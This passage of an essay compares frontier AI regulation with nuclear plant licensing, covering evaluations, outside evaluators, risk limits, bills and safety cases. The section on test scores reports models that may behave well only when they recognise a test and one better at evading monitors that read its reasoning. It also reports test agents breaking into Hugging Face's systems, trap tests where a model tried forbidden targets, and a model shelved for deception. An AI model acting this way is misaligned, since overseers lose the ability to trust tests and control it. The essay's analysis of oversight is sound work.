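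The doubt is reasonable, because nobody can safely test the ability by asking a model to design a new pathogen and then making the pathogen. Testers have to rely on partial evidence, such as how well a model does on separate steps and what biologists think of its answers. This evidence can support a conclusion about the model they tested, but it is less useful for predicting how close the next model will be to having the ability, especially if the current one lacks only a single necessary skill.

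Anthropic had also rewritten this threshold in May 2026, six months before applying it to Mythos 5.2, "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but an AI company can revise the standard it will later judge itself by, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant cannot rewrite the boundary between a White and a Yellow finding.

### Why test scores can mislead

A developer can get a low score from a dangerous model by not trying hard enough. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. These can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, then in ten attempts it will succeed at least once with probability

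1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Testers who allow one attempt would report 20 percent, and testers who allow ten would report 89 percent. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. It had also promised a safety margin, meaning that its tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale took a model past a threshold, but it found that one set of tests could not confirm that margin.

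Tools change the results too. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra are for the version available to approved defenders, not the one ordinary customers get. OpenAI deliberately gives the two groups different versions, so a single score can't measure both what the model can do and what most users can get it to do.

Developers also choose the tests. OpenAI had good reason to replace a hacking test whose answers might have leaked, and outsiders would have trusted the perfect score less if it had not. But a company could also replace a test for bad reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

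A more awkward problem is that models may recognize tests. After agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a trap from the test's hardest tasks. A model could do the assigned task or attack the security systems around it. With its usual safeguards off, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may behave much better, or it may be better at noticing traps.

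Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate will be 5 percent. If its successor recognises nine-tenths of them, the measured rate will be 1 percent. The developer would then report a fivefold improvement, although both models overstep equally often when working for customers.

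OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report released with the model, says that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are more worrying together, because reading a model's reasoning is one way to notice that it has recognised a test. A model that can keep this recognition out of its reasoning would seem less aware of being tested than it is.

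The tests are still useful. If a model builds a working attack on a hardened browser, it certainly has that ability. But test results are much better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, or that it will behave well when nobody is testing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies choose the tests and interpret the results, so it matters a good deal whether anyone else can check them. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had "employee-like access". Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same kind of access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR,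 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms of outside assessments vary a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* resulted from the deeper access. The OpenAI conditions below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

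| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
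| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use |

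Evaluators can usually reveal that a redaction affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are real protections, but the ban on discussing internal models would prevent Transluce from publishing its results on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached customers. The public would learn much less about models OpenAI didn't think were good enough to release than about those it did.

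Several critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI set up the programme without being forced to, but thinks Goodfire's part in it looks a lot like contract work.

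Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, which is not many for a company of that size. Still, METR later published a disagreement with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, and no one could have discovered from the public Risk Report alone how uncertain the private version was.

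The NRC also relied on the owner's information at Davis-Besse. But a plant owner must by law give the NRC accurate information, and the NRC can send in inspectors or order a shutdown without the owner's consent. METR and Transluce have only the access a company agrees to, and neither can stop a release.

Redaction also prevents outside readers from finding METR's mistakes. A critic of SaferAI's ransomware model can replace one assumption and see how the result changes. But someone who reads that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before can't see most of the evidence that METR found persuasive, and has to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent.

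### Judgment under competition

The companies have a fair case for keeping judgment in the process. Rules written in advance go out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework in December 2023 and now considers it obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A fixed limit on capability would have blocked GPT-6 Astra however good its safeguards were, and it would not have covered deception in GPT-6.1 Astra unless someone had thought to include it.

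OpenAI has also made some expensive decisions based on judgment. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

Critics answer that a company's judgment will shift when a competitor gets ahead. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The phrase "sufficiently minimize" can mean a 1 percent chance of failure or a 10 percent chance, and a company under pressure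 can switch between them without revising the text.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. That could be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and it is strongest when competition is most intense.

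In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it would have had that freedom without any policy. The old promise was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing, and a company tempted to continue would have had to explain itself.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the critics, because no published numerical limit required it. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. The decision would have been harder if a competitor had been ahead and OpenAI had needed GPT-6.1 Astra to catch up.

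## Proposals to license frontier AI as nuclear plants are licensed

A licence would bind every developer in a country at once, so no company would lose its lead by being careful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to slow down. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks none of them can do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Licensing proposals differ mainly in what a developer would have to show, and few depend on a number.

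### A yearly limit on the risk of extinction

Russell's proposal depends on a risk figure. He would make developers show that the risk from a system is below a stated limit before anyone may use it. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform (2025), summarizing a podcast, gives his limit as 1 in 100 million a year. He also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so the limit on extinction would be one of several.

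His starting figure is much stricter than those regulators use. The NRC's objective for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and Finland's for new plants is 1 in 100,000. 1 in 10 million is closer to what designers calculate for the newest reactors. But the limit on extinction is not especially strict for what it covers. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 expected deaths a year.

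Russell concludes that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The interview sets his limit beside guesses by company heads about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, such as 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Dividing even the lower guess by the looser limit gives a bigger multiple than Russell's:

0.10 / 0.00000001 = 10 million

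But the guesses have no time period, and the limit is a yearly rate. The same mismatch confused the argument over Davis-Besse. If Amodei's 25 percent covered 25 years, it would be a little over 1 percent a year, about a million times the looser limit. The guesses are also about AI in general, but a regulator would have to decide about one model.

No developer could demonstrate compliance from experience, because by the 3/N rule that would take 300 million years without an extinction. Russell would prefer a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, describes one with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification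 within the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

A regulator could check such a proof without understanding the AI's billions of parameters, but the proof holds only if the world model is right. A valid proof based on a world model that omitted tsunamis would have had the same gap as TEPCO's risk assessments for Fukushima.

### The chance of losing control

Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very advanced AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above roughly 3 in a million,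 and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theorists, wrote in 1976 that there had never been such a probability because ignition was impossible. The physicists had calculated that burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, by a good margin. If Bethe was right, the physicists in Tegmark's precedent relied on a physical argument, and somebody attached the number afterwards.

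Tegmark and three students, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, tried to put numbers on part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied four games in which a weaker AI has to keep a stronger one in check, for example by finding a flaw that the stronger one has hidden in a program. They rated the players' general ability on the Elo scale, which chess players use. In chess, the expected score of the stronger player is

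1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

so a gap of 400 points means about 10 points out of every 11. The researchers then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each one checking a slightly stronger AI. With a gap of 400 between the first overseer and the final system, the chain succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in the other three.

Losing a debate is very different from losing control of the world, and only judgment can connect the two. Tegmark has put the Compton constant above 90 percent for a race to build AI far beyond human ability, but he did not propose a maximum. He hopes that if several companies calculated the figure and roughly agreed, governments would feel pressure to act. The figure would then inform political decisions, whereas Russell's limit would determine whether a system could be approved. An estimate could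 still be used with that limit to reject a system, though not to approve one. If the best estimate of the probability of failure is about 50 percent and the limit is 1 in 100 million, the system would exceed the limit even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* appeared in November 2026 without naming an author or sponsor. Its plan for the United States has three parts. Federal agencies, including the Energy Department's national laboratories and the standards institute NIST, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months, after testing them against real incidents. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

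Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would review safeguards while a model is being built, but would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. The third part would require military AI contractors to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and contractors that knowingly hid them could face civil penalties. The framework does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release, which is the main power a licence gives a regulator.

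It sets no limit on risk, and neither do its two models, the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Energy Department sorts nuclear buildings into three categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Under the 1992 version of its standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was enough to put a building in the lowest category, and 900 grams was enough for the middle one. These amounts are based on the dose that people nearby could receive in an accident, however unlikely. The CDC's four biosafety levels depend on how easily a microbe spreads, how sick it makes people, and what the laboratory does with it. Ebola virus belongs at level 4, where staff wear sealed suits or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets.

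Regulators can check an amount of plutonium by weighing it. AI has no comparable quantity, since training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. The agencies would have to define levels by what a model can do, with a test for each ability and a pass mark for each test. The scheme would still depend on numbers, though on measured abilities rather than calculated risks.

Resident examiners would clearly be better than evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill. But the NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust and boric acid and didn't understand what they meant.

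### Redundancy without a number

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why he quit in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he thinks the resulting failures are getting more dangerous as the models improve.

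Robinson wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget). The aim is that no single human mistake can lead to disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

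This is defence in depth, which needs no risk figure but does need the layers to fail independently. A filter and a monitor may not fail independently if a developer builds both from the same model. Robinson also blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and a licence that can require a second safeguard can't easily make people take their time.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

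On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced a voluntary accord on what Trump calls super intelligence. According to *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, board supervision, independent outside audits, and attention to cyber and biological risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock objects that nobody can enforce it, so it is unclear who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous ability.

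Voluntary schemes can work. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj points to the nuclear industry, which regulated itself. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants, and the ratings affect their insurance costs. But the NRC could always step in if the institute failed, and the accord has no regulator that could do the same.

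Three bills would create a regulator for frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What else the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each advanced model's release |
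| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach, so the accord leaves less freedom than its wording suggests. In their account, none of the bills depends on a calculated risk. The SAFE AI Act could lead to a numerical limit, but on the growth of capabilities rather than on risk. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time in AI, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

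Even independent testers could be too lenient if AI developers choose and pay them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top ratings.

Senators have also discussed a milder requirement, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A company can document its precautions much more easily than it can prove that the remaining risk is small.

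In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the law. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before a release, and the government has no power to halt one. The committee of MPs wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide how much risk society accepts.

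### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that, without safeguards, breaks into a water company's control network in a third of tests. The developer plans to add a filter, live monitoring and bans for suspicious accounts.

Under a numerical limit, the regulator might allow a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone uses the model to cut off a city's water. The developer assumes that 50 people a year will seriously try, that 1 in 100 of them will get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 10,000 of those will succeed. That puts the risk at 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit. A critic who assumes that 200 people will try, that 1 in 20 will get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 2,000 of those will succeed would put it at about 1 in 200, or 50 times the limit.

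Developer: 50 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 per year

Critic: 200 × 0.05 × 0.0005 = 0.005 per year

The developer's figure is half the limit, and the critic's is 50 times it. Testers could narrow the disagreement about the safeguards, but nobody can know in advance how many attackers there will be next year.

**Hazard levels** avoid that problem. If the level for dangerous hacking begins at one success in four, this model has reached it and must have whatever safeguards the level requires. But the developer could test the model again with fewer attempts per task and report one success in five. The regulator would also be assuming the required safeguards are enough. The levels cover only dangers that someone has already written down, so a scheme based on hacking and weapons would not have caught the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

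A **safety case** is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, a reactor's operator writes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for weaknesses in it. The evidence normally includes a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Google DeepMind already uses safety cases internally for its most capable models, and a licensing regime would add a reviewer who doesn't work for the company.

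*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems with a good record have judged it safe. The developer in the example can't use the first argument because the model can hack. It would have to argue that the filter, the monitoring and the bans work together, and a good reviewer would ask what happens when a banned user opens 50 new accounts.

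A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had left 40 percent of the hazards open. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

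| Design | What the regulator would need | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | A full list of scenarios, and data on attackers | Leave out a scenario, or split one product into several that each meet the limit |
| Hazard levels | Tests that bring out everything a model can do | Test half-heartedly, or lobby over where the lines go |
| Safety case | Reviewers who know as much as the developer | Hide a weak step in a long document |

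Of the three, only the safety case prompts a reviewer to ask what the developer forgot. It also needs the most expertise, and Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems.

### When nobody can show that the risk is low

If no method can show that a model meets a limit, the limit is in effect a ban. Russell may not mind, since he signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but legislators who vote for a technical limit may not realize they are voting for a ban. A limit is still better than an outright ban in one respect, because developers know what they would have to show to get a model approved.

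Refusing a license can also do harm. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A longer refusal could lead to deaths. Suppose that a model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 people a year, and has a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone. That risk is 100 times Russell's looser limit, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than the model would prevent. This calculation can't settle whether to license the model. Someone who adds up expected deaths would license it, but someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because nobody would come afterwards, might refuse.

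Refusing a license may not remove the risk. The British committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A user who can't get a licensed product may turn to a foreign one with weaker safeguards.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She is mainly concerned with weapons, but her point that much of the harm from AI would come after release, when people misuse a model, also applies to the comparison with reactors. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but no regulator can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the files. This difference weakens the comparison, but it is also a reason to be stricter before a model's release than the NRC is with reactors.

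Supporters of a limit reply to the first objection that if a developer can't show that its system is unlikely to kill everyone, that is a reason to refuse it a licence, and the developer should have to solve the problem. This puts the burden of proof on the people who create the risk and profit from it. It also keeps them from benefiting from ignorance, since otherwise a company that had studied its model less could more easily deny that it was dangerous.

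By that standard, though, nobody could have licensed the first commercial reactors, because the first full risk assessment came years after they started running. Regulators then learned a great deal from accidents the world could survive, including Three Mile Island, but nobody could learn from an extinction. The reply is therefore convincing for a system that could plausibly cause one, and much weaker for a model whose worst likely effect is more ransomware. To apply it, a regulator would first have to decide which kind of system it was reviewing, and a developer would have every reason to argue that its system was the less dangerous kind.
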